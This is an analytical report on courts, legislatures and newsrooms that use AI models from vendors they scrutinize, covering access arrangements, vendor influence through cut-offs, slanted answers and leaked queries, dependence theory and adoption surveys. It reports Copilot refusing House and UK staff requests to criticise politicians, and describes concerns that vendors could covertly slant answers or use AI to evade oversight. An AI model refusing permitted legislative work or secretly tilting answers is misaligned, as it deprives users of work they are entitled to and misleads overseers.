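# Courts, Legislatures and Newsrooms That Depend on the AI Vendors They Scrutinize

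## How an overseer comes to depend on an AI vendor

Courts, legislatures and news organisations are oversight institutions when they scrutinize companies and governments. Many now do part of this work with AI language models, which answer questions and draft text. They get most of these models from a few companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A vendor is a company that supplies a model or the cloud service through which people use it. A problem arises when an institution has to question, regulate, judge or report on its own vendor.

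An early public example came on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about rules for AI. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording that sounded like him. He then explained that cloning software had produced the voice and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the words (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Later, Senator Marsha Blackburn said she had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate AI, and called the answer "very balanced".

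Blumenthal meant his recording as a demonstration, but by the summer of 2026 using AI this way had become ordinary office work. In *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Republican aide describes a subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. The article does not name the hearing or the tool. But both chambers of Congress have cleared their staff to use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, so an aide preparing a hearing on either company may draft the questions with that company's product.

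OpenAI has a stake in those questions. In 2023, Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, he and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged another Senate committee to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Nothing in the 2023 transcript suggests that OpenAI had tilted ChatGPT's answers. Blumenthal raised only the hypothetical worry that the chatbot could have written an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender. Any aide would catch that at first reading, but it would be harder to notice that a list of hearing questions left out the most awkward one, because the list would still look complete.

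### What the institutions oversee and what they use models for

Legislatures now regularly question AI companies. In a letter to OpenAI, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the chairman and the senior Democrat of a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote that they wanted to understand the limits of security guardrails and how companies could better secure the environments in which they develop and test models. In October 2026 a UK House of Commons committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's advance list of questions included whether AI companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent safety testing (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI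 and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

Staff in Congress use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, draft amendments and prepare hearings. In *Can Congress Use AI?*, Tews (2026) interviews Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, who describes aides turning complicated budget policy into talking points and translating federal resources for constituents. A serious argument for this use is that Congress needs to keep up with executive agencies, which are adopting AI fast. One person familiar with House operations told the Post that a House that fell behind them would not be "performing effective oversight". Abstaining can also leave lawmakers without experience of the tools they are debating. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices have chatbots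 but no authorization for the more advanced tools that the debate on AI safety is about.

Courts decide suits against vendors and rule on whether governments have acted lawfully. They use AI to transcribe, translate, sort incoming cases and look for causes of delay, according to Markovich's *Scaling Justice* (2026), published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools for legal work. Judges and clerks also use general-purpose chatbots on their own initiative, often without guidance. Some of this use comes close to judging. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recount in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security) that the US circuit judge Kevin Newsom began in 2024 to ask AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. They add that a judge may not have to disclose this. Markovich points out that even in clerical work, a summary may omit nuance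 and suggested wording can influence how a judge frames a case.

News organisations report on companies and governments, and their journalists use language models to transcribe interviews, search large sets of documents, translate, and draft headlines or summaries. The vendor is often also a publisher's commercial adversary. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar pressed Altman on paying local newspapers for the content that AI companies use. A newspaper can buy a model from a company while seeking payment from it and investigating it.

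### What a language model is

Developers train a language model rather than writing its rules by hand. They feed text to a network of simple processing units, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

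The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, divides this training into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by giving it further examples, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, until the results meet their specification. This stage shapes much of how a model responds, including what it declines to do. Altman described it to the senators as the developer telling the model, "Here's what I want you to reflect."

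Users rarely interact with an AI model on its own. In the review's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system includes a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the company running the service places before the user's question. Users usually can't see these instructions, which may set a tone, supply facts or rule out subjects. The system also includes a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. The company can rewrite the system prompt in a few minutes without changing the product's name, whereas changing the model's weights requires new training.

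### Four ways of getting a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a court or newspaper almost always uses a model that someone else has trained.

The simplest way for an overseer to come to depend on an AI vendor is through API access, which means using a model over the internet while it runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's servers. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another. Using a chatbot in a web browser puts the customer in the same position. The model's weights stay on the servers, which receive every question and send back every answer.

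One variant of this is an office suite with a built-in model, which many institutions adopt with little deliberation because they already write their letters in the suite. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* prints the notice in which the US Senate's administrators approved three chatbots for work with Senate data. According to the notice, Copilot Chat is part of the Senate's Microsoft 365 environment and appears as a sidebar in Word and Excel. It receives only what a user puts into a prompt and does not search mail or shared folders by itself, and the data stays in Microsoft's government cloud. Even with these limits, users' questions are on Microsoft's machines, beside the Senate's other documents. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the contracts restrict what the vendors may do with users' questions. When the reporter for FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot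 approved for use with Senate data* asked about the usage agreements, Microsoft declined to comment and OpenAI and Google did not respond.

In an isolated deployment, the vendor's closed model runs in an environment that the customer controls, where the vendor can neither see nor change it. The best-known example is the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* gives the same account for classified networks. Anthropic had an incentive to say this, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, but the Pentagon ran the networks and was well placed to contradict it. Few courts or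 parliaments, and hardly any newspapers, have such an environment.

The remaining way is to self-host an open-weight model, which means downloading weights that the developer has released to anyone under a licence and running them on hardware the institution controls. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, similarly defines an open model by the public release of its weights. IISD, a Canadian policy institute, notes in its summary of the safety review that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. This worries safety experts, but it also makes the models attractive to an overseer, because the developer cannot trace how a committee uses its downloaded copy. If the institution rents the same model from a cloud company, however, it is back to API access, with the cloud company in the vendor's place.

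The table sets out what each party is technically able to do. Contracts and laws may forbid some of it.

| Way of getting the model | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can read the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The vendor or the cloud company, at once | The vendor, at any time | The vendor or the cloud company |
| Office suite with a model built in | The suite's supplier; the model's maker, if that is another company; the institution's administrators | The suite's supplier and the model's maker | The suite's supplier, which often also stores the institution's mail and files; in many cases the institution's administrators |
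| Isolated deployment | The institution; the vendor only by withholding renewals or new versions | The institution, by choosing which version to install; the vendor only before delivery | The institution and any contractor that runs the environment |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The institution | The institution; the developer only before release | The institution |

In every row of the table, the developer keeps the power to shape the model's answers through training. Training may introduce a slant, meaning a systematic tilt in answers or refusals that favours some party or view. Any such slant is in the weights, so an overseer that downloads the model gets it too. Isolation and self-hosting therefore do much more to keep the overseer's questions private than to keep the answers unbiased.

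### Four routes of influence

A vendor can cut off a whole class of customers for its own reasons. Anthropic has said publicly that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Customers can also lose access without being targeted, when a vendor retires a model or tightens its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the model. The harm depends on what alternatives they have. House staff can turn to several approved chatbots, including Claude, which the Senate has not approved. A court that relies on one software suite for filing, mail and drafting would have a harder time switching.

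Shaping answers is harder to notice because the service keeps running. The vendor can do it in training, in the system prompt or in a filter, without intending any harm. House staff have already encountered one example: Copilot declines requests to criticize a party, a politician or a political group, and The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a refusal that a staffer had shared. Many people would call that a sensible restraint in a taxpayer-funded tool. It is also awkward in a legislature, where criticizing politicians is a large part of the job, and it shows how a product setting can affect which tasks staff get help with. Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice an omission or a gentler phrasing, especially if they consult only one model and have nothing to compare its answer with.

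The third danger is that the vendor learns of a confidential inquiry. A draft list of hearing questions reveals the line of attack, and a reporter who uploads a leaked contract reveals the story. Describing OpenAI's safeguards to the Senate in 2023, Altman said, "We also importantly have monitoring." He was talking about catching people who mass-produce election falsehoods, but a company that can detect such a pattern has systems that process what users type. Users type a great deal, including one congressional aide who told the Post that he had loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with and which pitches had worked. He was unsure what House rules allow.

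Lastly, a third party may pressure the vendor into doing any of these things. A government can demand stored prompts, and a court can add a non-disclosure order, which forbids the vendor to tell the customer. A government can also threaten a company's contracts or bar agencies from buying its products, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026. The vendor's good intentions therefore offer little protection to a court or newspaper that depends on it.

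### When the supplier is a government

A private vendor's interests are comparatively narrow. It cares about its own regulation, lawsuits, rivals and reputation, and has no position on most of what a court or newspaper does. Customers can sometimes leave for a competitor. Schneier and Sanders worry about a single dominant product, built and operated by a Big Tech company, being used throughout the judiciary. They don't object to independent judges choosing their own AI tools.

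A government has an interest in nearly everything that oversight institutions examine, and it has powers that no company has. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Christopher Coons said that China insists that AI developed there reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party. In that arrangement, a private company builds the model and the state limits what it can answer. A state can also build the model itself. Schneier and Sanders write that the French government produced its own model to help Parliament consider amendments. A model that a state builds or hosts under its own jurisdiction, often with public money, is called a sovereign model. It can free a parliament from depending on foreign companies, but if the executive runs it, the parliament depends on the body whose bills it is amending.

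An overseer's independence therefore depends heavily on which part of the state controls the servers. A parliament that runs a model on its own servers, with its own staff, is in the bottom row of the table. If a justice ministry runs the servers on which judges query a model, the ministry can stop the model, change it and read the judges' questions, and it may be a party to the case.

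## What theories of capture and dependence predict

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a public regulator to end up serving the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971. In the crudest version, the industry pays through campaign contributions, gifts, or better jobs for former regulators. After the 2008 financial crisis, scholars took more interest in cultural capture, in which regulators mix with the people they supervise and come to share their view of what is good for the public. In both versions, the regulator could still do its daily work without the industry's help.

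*Could Digital Platforms Capture The Media Through Infrastructure?* (Nechushtai, 2018) defines infrastructural capture as the condition in which a scrutinizing body cannot operate sustainably without physical or digital resources supplied by the businesses it oversees. Nechushtai applied the concept to the news industry's reliance on Google and Facebook. By the mid-2010s, search engines and social media each supplied roughly a third of news sites' traffic. The same companies also provided email, document editing and audience statistics, so a story could pass through their products at every stage, from reporting to reader comments. Nechushtai compared this to Goldman Sachs holding the keys to the offices of its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An individual regulator can resist influence that comes through gifts or friendship, but no single reporter or editor can replace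 the company that brings the readers.

She wrote only of potential capture, said that journalists who use Google's products can still judge Google critically, and left it to later researchers to measure any effect on coverage. Her strongest example is historical. Western Union ran the telegraph lines that American newsrooms could not do without, and it used that position to secure coverage that suited its business.

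Later work, *Capture Beyond the Platforms* (Sjøvaag, Ferrer-Conill and Olsen), extends the argument to equipment that journalists never see. It maps the infrastructure that Norwegian news depends on: undersea cables, the exchange points where networks pass traffic to each other, the delivery networks that keep copies of pages close to readers, and the data centres and clouds that store and process everything. Private foreign companies own most of it, so a newsroom that swaps one chatbot for another may stay on the same cloud. Dependence can also begin with a grant. *A Datafied Society* (Ferrer-Conill, Sjøvaag and Olsen, 2023), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes research on Google's innovation grants to news outlets in Africa and the Middle East. That research found that outlets built their new tools on the platforms' technology and came to need the platforms more.

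Few users of AI models meet Nechushtai's definition yet. A court that lost its chatbot would work more slowly, but it would still hear cases. Her concept describes extreme dependence, and most oversight institutions are only moderately dependent.

### Dependence as a matter of degree

Resource dependence theory covers the middle of that scale. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argued that organisations are shaped by whoever controls the resources they need. They built on the sociologist Richard Emerson's proposition that one party's dependence on another grows with how much it wants what the other controls, and shrinks with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. From this they drew three determinants of dependence, which Gustiawan (2021) lists in *The Control System and External Control of Organization* as the importance of the resource, someone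 else's discretion over its allocation and use, and the lack of substitutes.

AI vendors have wide discretion, since they write the usage policy and can rewrite the system prompt at will, but substitutes exist because several companies sell models of similar quality. The importance of the model varies from office to office, and price is a poor guide to it. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource can account for a tiny share of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation would stop functioning without it.

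The theory also predicts that giving in is a bad long-term policy, because a supplier that gets its way once expects to succeed again and asks for more.

Nienhüser cites a 1972 survey as evidence that dependence changes behaviour. In it, Pfeffer asked Israeli managers how they would respond to hypothetical demands from the state. The larger the share of a company's sales that went to state bodies, the more willing its managers were to comply. An editor who wonders what a vendor might do is in a fairly similar position. But the managers faced no real demands, and their businesses had no duty to scrutinize the state. A newspaper whose reputation rests on standing up to powerful companies might well resist for longer.

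Scholars disagree about how well the theory has held up. Nienhüser considers it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more cautious. They note that the early studies of mergers and shared directors used industry averages, which need not hold for any single firm. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, address the complaint that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". The broad claim that depending on others gives them power is better supported than any prediction about how a particular court or newspaper will behave.

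The practical advice is to keep an alternative to any sole supplier. Where no alternative exists, customers can bargain as a group, because a supplier that could do without any one of them may still need the group. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, give the example of colleges that negotiate through a common association. Courts or local newspapers could do the same with an AI vendor.

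### Chokepoints and panopticons

A vendor also answers to a government. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states exploit the private networks that carry the world's money and information. Newcomers to these networks tend to connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, which makes that hub hard to avoid. Businesses build hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can use it for other purposes.

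Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its control over a network hub. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else, the state obtains information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub or penalizes them for using it. For an overseer that rents a model, the panopticon effect is a leak of its questions and the chokepoint effect is a loss of access. Neither effect covers slanted answers, because Farrell and Newman were writing about networks that carry other people's messages, whereas a language model writes the message itself.

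A state can use a hub in this way only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies able to compel the company that runs it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States, acting with its allies, could watch and cut off users of the international bank messaging system. They thought it could only watch users of the internet, because it had no institutions for demanding that other states be disconnected. US sanctions on the International Criminal Court have since made the loss of American digital services a practical worry for a court. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses a wider definition in which any "actor" may exploit its position in a network, which would include a vendor acting for its own reasons.

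If courts or newsrooms built a shared AI service to get away from a vendor, states could end up using that service to apply pressure, as happened with the bank-messaging system SWIFT. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York was promoting its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors feared becoming dependent on it, so they founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels. It worked so well that by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and states could apply pressure through it. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that have many suppliers and need no network to deliver them. An open-weight model comes close to meeting both conditions once an institution has downloaded it, but a rented model does not.

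### When an overseer would soften its own inquiry

A vendor may influence an overseer without doing anything, because the overseer can hold back in advance to avoid losing access. In a simple model, it is rational for the overseer to choose a milder inquiry over a full one when p × L is greater than B. Here p is how much the full inquiry raises the chance of losing access, L is the loss the overseer would then suffer, and B is the extra value to it of the full inquiry.

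Suppose a newspaper's investigations desk is preparing a story about an AI vendor whose model saves the desk 40 staff hours a week. The editor thinks the full story is worth 60 staff hours more than a mild one. The unit is artificial, but editors make a similar judgement when they decide how long to keep a reporter on a story. The editor also guesses that running the full version would raise the chance of losing the model by ten percentage points.

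If the desk can switch vendors in two weeks, it stands to lose 2 × 40 = 80 hours. The expected loss is 0.10 × 80 = 8 hours, far below 60, so the editor runs the full story. If switching would take six months, because the desk has built its archive search and document tools around this one model, it stands to lose 26 × 40 = 1,040 hours. The expected loss is then 104 hours, and the editor softens the story. The editor would soften the story once the chance of losing access reached B/L, which is 75 per cent with a two-week switch and just under 6 per cent with a six-month one.

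If the desk instead has three vendors, any one of which could take over all the work at once, it suffers the six-month loss only if all three withdraw. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and the expected loss is about one hour. This estimate overstates the risk for a story about one vendor, because its two competitors have little reason to object.

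But suppose the story is about a government with power over all three vendors. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the government presses them and they all comply, the expected loss is again 104 hours.

| Situation | Added chance of losing all access | Loss if that happens (staff hours) | Expected loss (staff hours) | Editor's choice when B is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, two-week switch | 10% | 80 | 8 | Full story |
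| One vendor, six-month switch | 10% | 1,040 | 104 | Softened |
| Three vendors, independent decisions | 0.1% | 1,040 | About 1 | Full story |
| Three vendors, pressure from one government | 10% | 1,040 | 104 | Softened |

Mixed cases give results close to those in the last row. If the three vendors are otherwise independent, the editor gives way once the chance of common pressure passes about 5.7 per cent, almost the same point as with a single vendor. Buying from several American companies therefore protects a newspaper well against pressure from any one of them, but hardly at all against pressure from Washington. A supplier in another jurisdiction, or a model on the newspaper's own machines, would give more protection against Washington.

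In this model, p is the editor's belief about how likely the vendor is to retaliate, so a vendor that would never retaliate can still get gentler coverage. The effect would also be hard to see, because the editor would mostly drop follow-up questions and minor unflattering stories that nobody would miss. A major scandal has a large B, so the editor would publish it at almost any plausible p.

Leakage alerts a vendor to an inquiry early, so it can prepare its answers, which lowers B, and react before publication, which raises p. If slant keeps the model from ever suggesting an awkward question, the editor has nothing to weigh.

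Real people differ from this editor in ways that mostly favour the full inquiry. Professional pride raises B, and so does the prospect that backing down once will invite further demands, which a one-off calculation leaves out. A judge with a secure post may care little about the cost of switching the court's software, because it comes out of someone else's budget. But B counts only what the inquiry is worth to the overseer. The public may value it far more, and that extra value doesn't keep the editor from softening the story.

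### Adoption and the concentration of power

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the same dependence as part of a larger worry that a small group could use AI to take control of a state, either in a coup or more slowly, such as by weakening people's ability to understand what is going on. In this literature, courts, legislatures and the press matter as checks that such a group would have to overcome.

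In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025), Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight and push their own policies. She expects the danger to grow as agencies automate critical work and the market concentrates, especially if a government lacks staff who can compare products or maintain systems in-house. In the model above, this means L rises year by year. She adds that officials may unknowingly rely on systems that someone has shaped to advance an agenda in ways that are hard to detect.

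Yet she mainly recommends that the US government adopt AI faster, with safeguards. Like those who want Congress to keep pace with executive agencies, she worries that institutions without AI will fall behind the bodies they oversee. Vaintrob adds that institutions that wait may have to adopt AI hastily during a crisis, when they will skip testing and have less bargaining power. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal use has since accelerated, mostly in a few large agencies.

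Vaintrob's paper is a forecast and an argument about priorities. It does not document a vendor that has escaped scrutiny by supplying AI. The closest it comes is a remark that companies like Microsoft "may already be enjoying similar dynamics".

### The objection from ordinary suppliers

On one view, an AI model is like any other office equipment. Overseers have always bought essential things from companies they scrutinize. Reporters used telephones to investigate telephone companies, and parliaments write software regulation in Microsoft Word. Legislatures and courts can also compel a supplier to produce documents and witnesses, and a newspaper can report a supplier's misconduct on its front page.

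Ordinary suppliers have shaped coverage and spied on journalists, which weakens the objection. Besides Western Union, Nechushtai mentions Vodafone Australia, which admitted in 2015 to hacking a reporter's phone to find the source of a critical story. But the reporter, a Vodafone customer, had published the story despite depending on the company's network, and the company's conduct became public.

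The objection is strong where the overseer has power of its own. Davis and Cobb stress that two organisations can depend on each other, as when General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body and Fisher Body needed General Motors as its main customer. AI vendors likewise want government contracts, favourable laws and good publicity. This dependence lowers p, because a vendor that cut off a congressional committee during an investigation would invite a subpoena and a harsher law, and one that cut off a large newspaper would give the paper another story to report.

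Dependent institutions can also win in politics. *Studying the infrastructural transformation* (2024), by AlgoSoc researchers on algorithms and public values, credits constant lobbying by publishers for a European rule on how platforms must moderate journalistic content. Many of the trade associations involved also cooperate with the big technology companies on other matters. A regulator can also turn a hub into something like a public utility. Farrell and Newman recount that SWIFT refused to admit the French post office until the European Commission held in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly and must open its network.

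A language model nevertheless shapes the work itself, which a telephone does not. A search engine or legal database also influences what its users find, but it returns a list of documents to read, while a model often produces a finished text. Unlike a word processor, a model can refuse a task because of its subject, as Copilot does when House staff ask it to criticize a politician. Prompts also reveal more than telephone records, which show whom a reporter called but not what she suspects or still cannot prove.

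The overseer's defenses work best against a cut-off, because it notices at once and usually knows who is responsible. They work less well against leaks and slant, which it may never discover. Their strength also depends on the overseer. The US Congress can summon the head of any American AI company, but the vendor's executives may decline to appear before a parliament elsewhere. A local newspaper with a single chatbot subscription has no subpoena power and few readers it could complain to.

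## Surveys of AI use in courts, legislatures and newsrooms

The more work an overseer has handed to a vendor's model, the more it would lose if the vendor withdrew. Surveys, interviews and a few internal documents give a rough idea of how much work overseers have handed over. The evidence is best for the US Congress and federal courts and thinner for other parliaments and state courts. The main study of newsrooms ended in 2023.

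### Legislatures

The US House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. By August about half of the licences were in use and House officials had extended the deal, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House uses more AI than that figure suggests, because staff can also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and some offices buy their own subscriptions. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that a lot of staff use Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which is not among the four products the article lists as approved. Her office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with text copied from a chat window, including the words "Claude responded".

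Much of the work is mundane. One press secretary asks Claude for the names of local reporters and says AI saves her three or four hours a week. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, looks up demographic figures with ChatGPT. Representative Mike Flood's use was closer to lawmaking. While working on a housing bill that has since passed, he asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. A wrong or slanted answer to such a question could affect what a law says.

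House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot constituents' personal information or let it finalise legislation. A manager must also approve its use for drafting talking points or letters to constituents, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. But when the Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, most of the staff said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a colleague whom the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking them. These interviews are enough to show the range of what people do, but not how common each practice is.

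Since 2023, Senate staff had been allowed to try chatbots for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop that the approval of Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in March 2026 was the first to cover official Senate data. Every Senate employee can have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT in addition to Copilot, so the number of licences is a poor measure of use. The New York Times could not establish how widespread use was. Wilson also complained that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, so outsiders have trouble counting even the vendors.

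The UK Parliament has been more open about its difficulties. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026), written by the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, describes Parliament's trial of the full version of Copilot, which can search the files a user has access to. Late in the trial, staff realised that old document-sharing links might let Copilot bring up material protected by parliamentary privilege, and they paused the full rollout. The Senate's version avoids this problem because it can access only prompts. Parliament still aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027, although Copilot's political filter has stopped one MP from using it to write a newsletter.

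Parliament's staff also built an assistant in Copilot to sort an MP's emails and draft replies. It was too costly and complex to put into service, so they are rebuilding it in Power Automate, which is cheaper and also made by Microsoft. Davies also describes a prototype, built by House of Lords staff, that summarises the written evidence sent to select committees. If such a summary left out an awkward submission about a vendor, committee members might never read the original.

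For the rest of Europe, the best source is the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, a conference of the European affairs committees of EU parliaments. The report covers replies from 36 parliaments and chambers. Seventeen used commercial or other externally developed AI tools, and 12 had built their own. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament appear in both groups, so 27 of the 36 used some AI tool. Fifteen of those relied entirely on outside tools. The other 12 may also depend on vendors, because a parliament can write its own software and still send every question to a vendor's model.

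The most common purposes were drafting or summarising documents (18 parliaments) and research (16). Five parliaments used AI to analyse legislative proposals. None reported using it for citizens' letters, although sorting constituents' mail is a familiar use in Congress. This may be because official replies cover the tools a parliament provides but not those that members' offices use on their own accounts. When COSAC asked about risks, 26 of 33 parliaments named accuracy, and 22 named data protection or other legal and ethical concerns. Dependence on a supplier was not among the risks tallied in the report.

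Worldwide, 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary survey data in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global association of national parliaments. The IPU has not yet published the full survey. The previous edition, *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024), drew on 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries, and if the new one has similar coverage, it leaves out many of the world's parliaments. The figure also counts a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe debates the same as one that uses it to draft questions to ministers. Officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 said that much use is informal and undeclared, and that members sometimes buy AI tools themselves.

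### Courts

US federal judges are the only group here for which researchers have drawn a random sample. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) selected 502 of the 1,738 judges in four kinds of federal court and asked them in December 2025 how often they used each of twelve named tools. Of the 112 judges who replied (22.3 per cent), 69 had used at least one of the tools in their work, but only 25 did so at least weekly.

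| Tool | Company | Judges who have used it at work (of 112) | Judges who use it at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools | Thomson Reuters | 43 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 32 | 5 |
| CoCounsel | Thomson Reuters | 23 | 9 |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini | Google | 17 | 3 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 9 | 2 |
| Grok | xAI | 5 | 1 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 3 | 0 |
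| Claude | Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Vincent AI | vLex | 1 | 0 |

Of the 112 judges who replied, 69 (62 per cent) used AI, with a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not reply add more uncertainty. If none of them used AI, the share in the whole sample would be 14 per cent (69 out of 502), and if all of them did, it would be 91 per cent (459 out of 502). Both extremes are very unlikely, but judges who are keen on AI may well have been more willing to answer, and those who use it quietly may have been less willing.

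The wording of a question also changes the answer. Fifteen judges who had reported using one of the named tools later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", and three of them were weekly users. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made a mistake or use the tools too rarely to count it. Some may not think of a feature in Westlaw, a database they have searched for decades, as AI.

Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30 per cent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. Five judges said AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions and for questions to ask at hearings, and that Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

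A third of the judges in the survey let their staff use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Several did not know whether their clerks used it. Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas district judge who co-wrote the survey, told MLex that the 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments" (*How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*). *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes the resulting choice for a judge: abstain, use a personal account on consumer terms, or rely on the AI that comes with Westlaw or Lexis. A judge who uses a personal account has none of the protections that a court might have negotiated.

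The evidence on state courts is weaker. In spring 2025, the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts surveyed 443 judges and court professionals, and 17 per cent said their court was using generative AI (LawSites, *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises*, 2025). The institute's next survey, *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), found that an overwhelming majority of respondents use AI in their work. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the first concerns use by courts and the second use by individuals. Only a little over 10 per cent of the 2026 respondents said their court had built AI into its operations, so official use may hardly have grown. The 2026 survey also had only 116 respondents, and its published summary gives no response rate.

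Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in these results, but it found that state court staff mostly use public chatbots such as ChatGPT instead of specialised legal tools like its own. This finding is unfavourable to its products, though the company could also use it to market them. Federal judges prefer the specialised tools, perhaps because they already have Westlaw and spend more time on legal research than a clerk's office does.

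The two organisations also interviewed 13 judges in ten states for NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes them as early adopters, and several compared the model to an intern. They give it only questions whose general answer they already know. A judge who does this has a fair chance of noticing a slanted answer, but it is harder to do when the model is summarising a long filing that the judge has not read.

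Figures from other countries are harder to compare. Ferrari (2026) describes Chinese courts as having gone much further than American ones in using AI, with software that finds similar cases and in some settings drafts judgments. China's government has promoted this, so a Chinese court's reliance on AI raises the question of government influence at least as much as vendor influence. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that 94 per cent of salaried judges in the UK took part in an official survey of judicial attitudes, which found them open to help from language models but cautious. These findings on attitudes do not show which companies' models the judges use.

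### Newsrooms and their income from AI companies

Felix Simon interviewed 134 people at 35 news organisations in the United States, the UK and Germany, along with 36 outside experts, for a study published by Columbia Journalism Review. He finished the first 121 interviews, at 33 publishers, by the end of 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the rest by September 2023. The study therefore describes the tools that newsrooms had before chatbots became routine. It remains useful because the companies behind those tools are largely the ones that sell language models today.

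Newsrooms used AI from Google, Amazon and Microsoft throughout their operations, including in investigations. One American organisation relied on an Amazon service to turn scanned documents into searchable text, and a growing number used Google's Pinpoint to explore large collections of documents. Almost all the newsrooms also ran at least some of their systems on one of the three companies' clouds. A reporter with a leaked file about Amazon might therefore have needed another way to read it.

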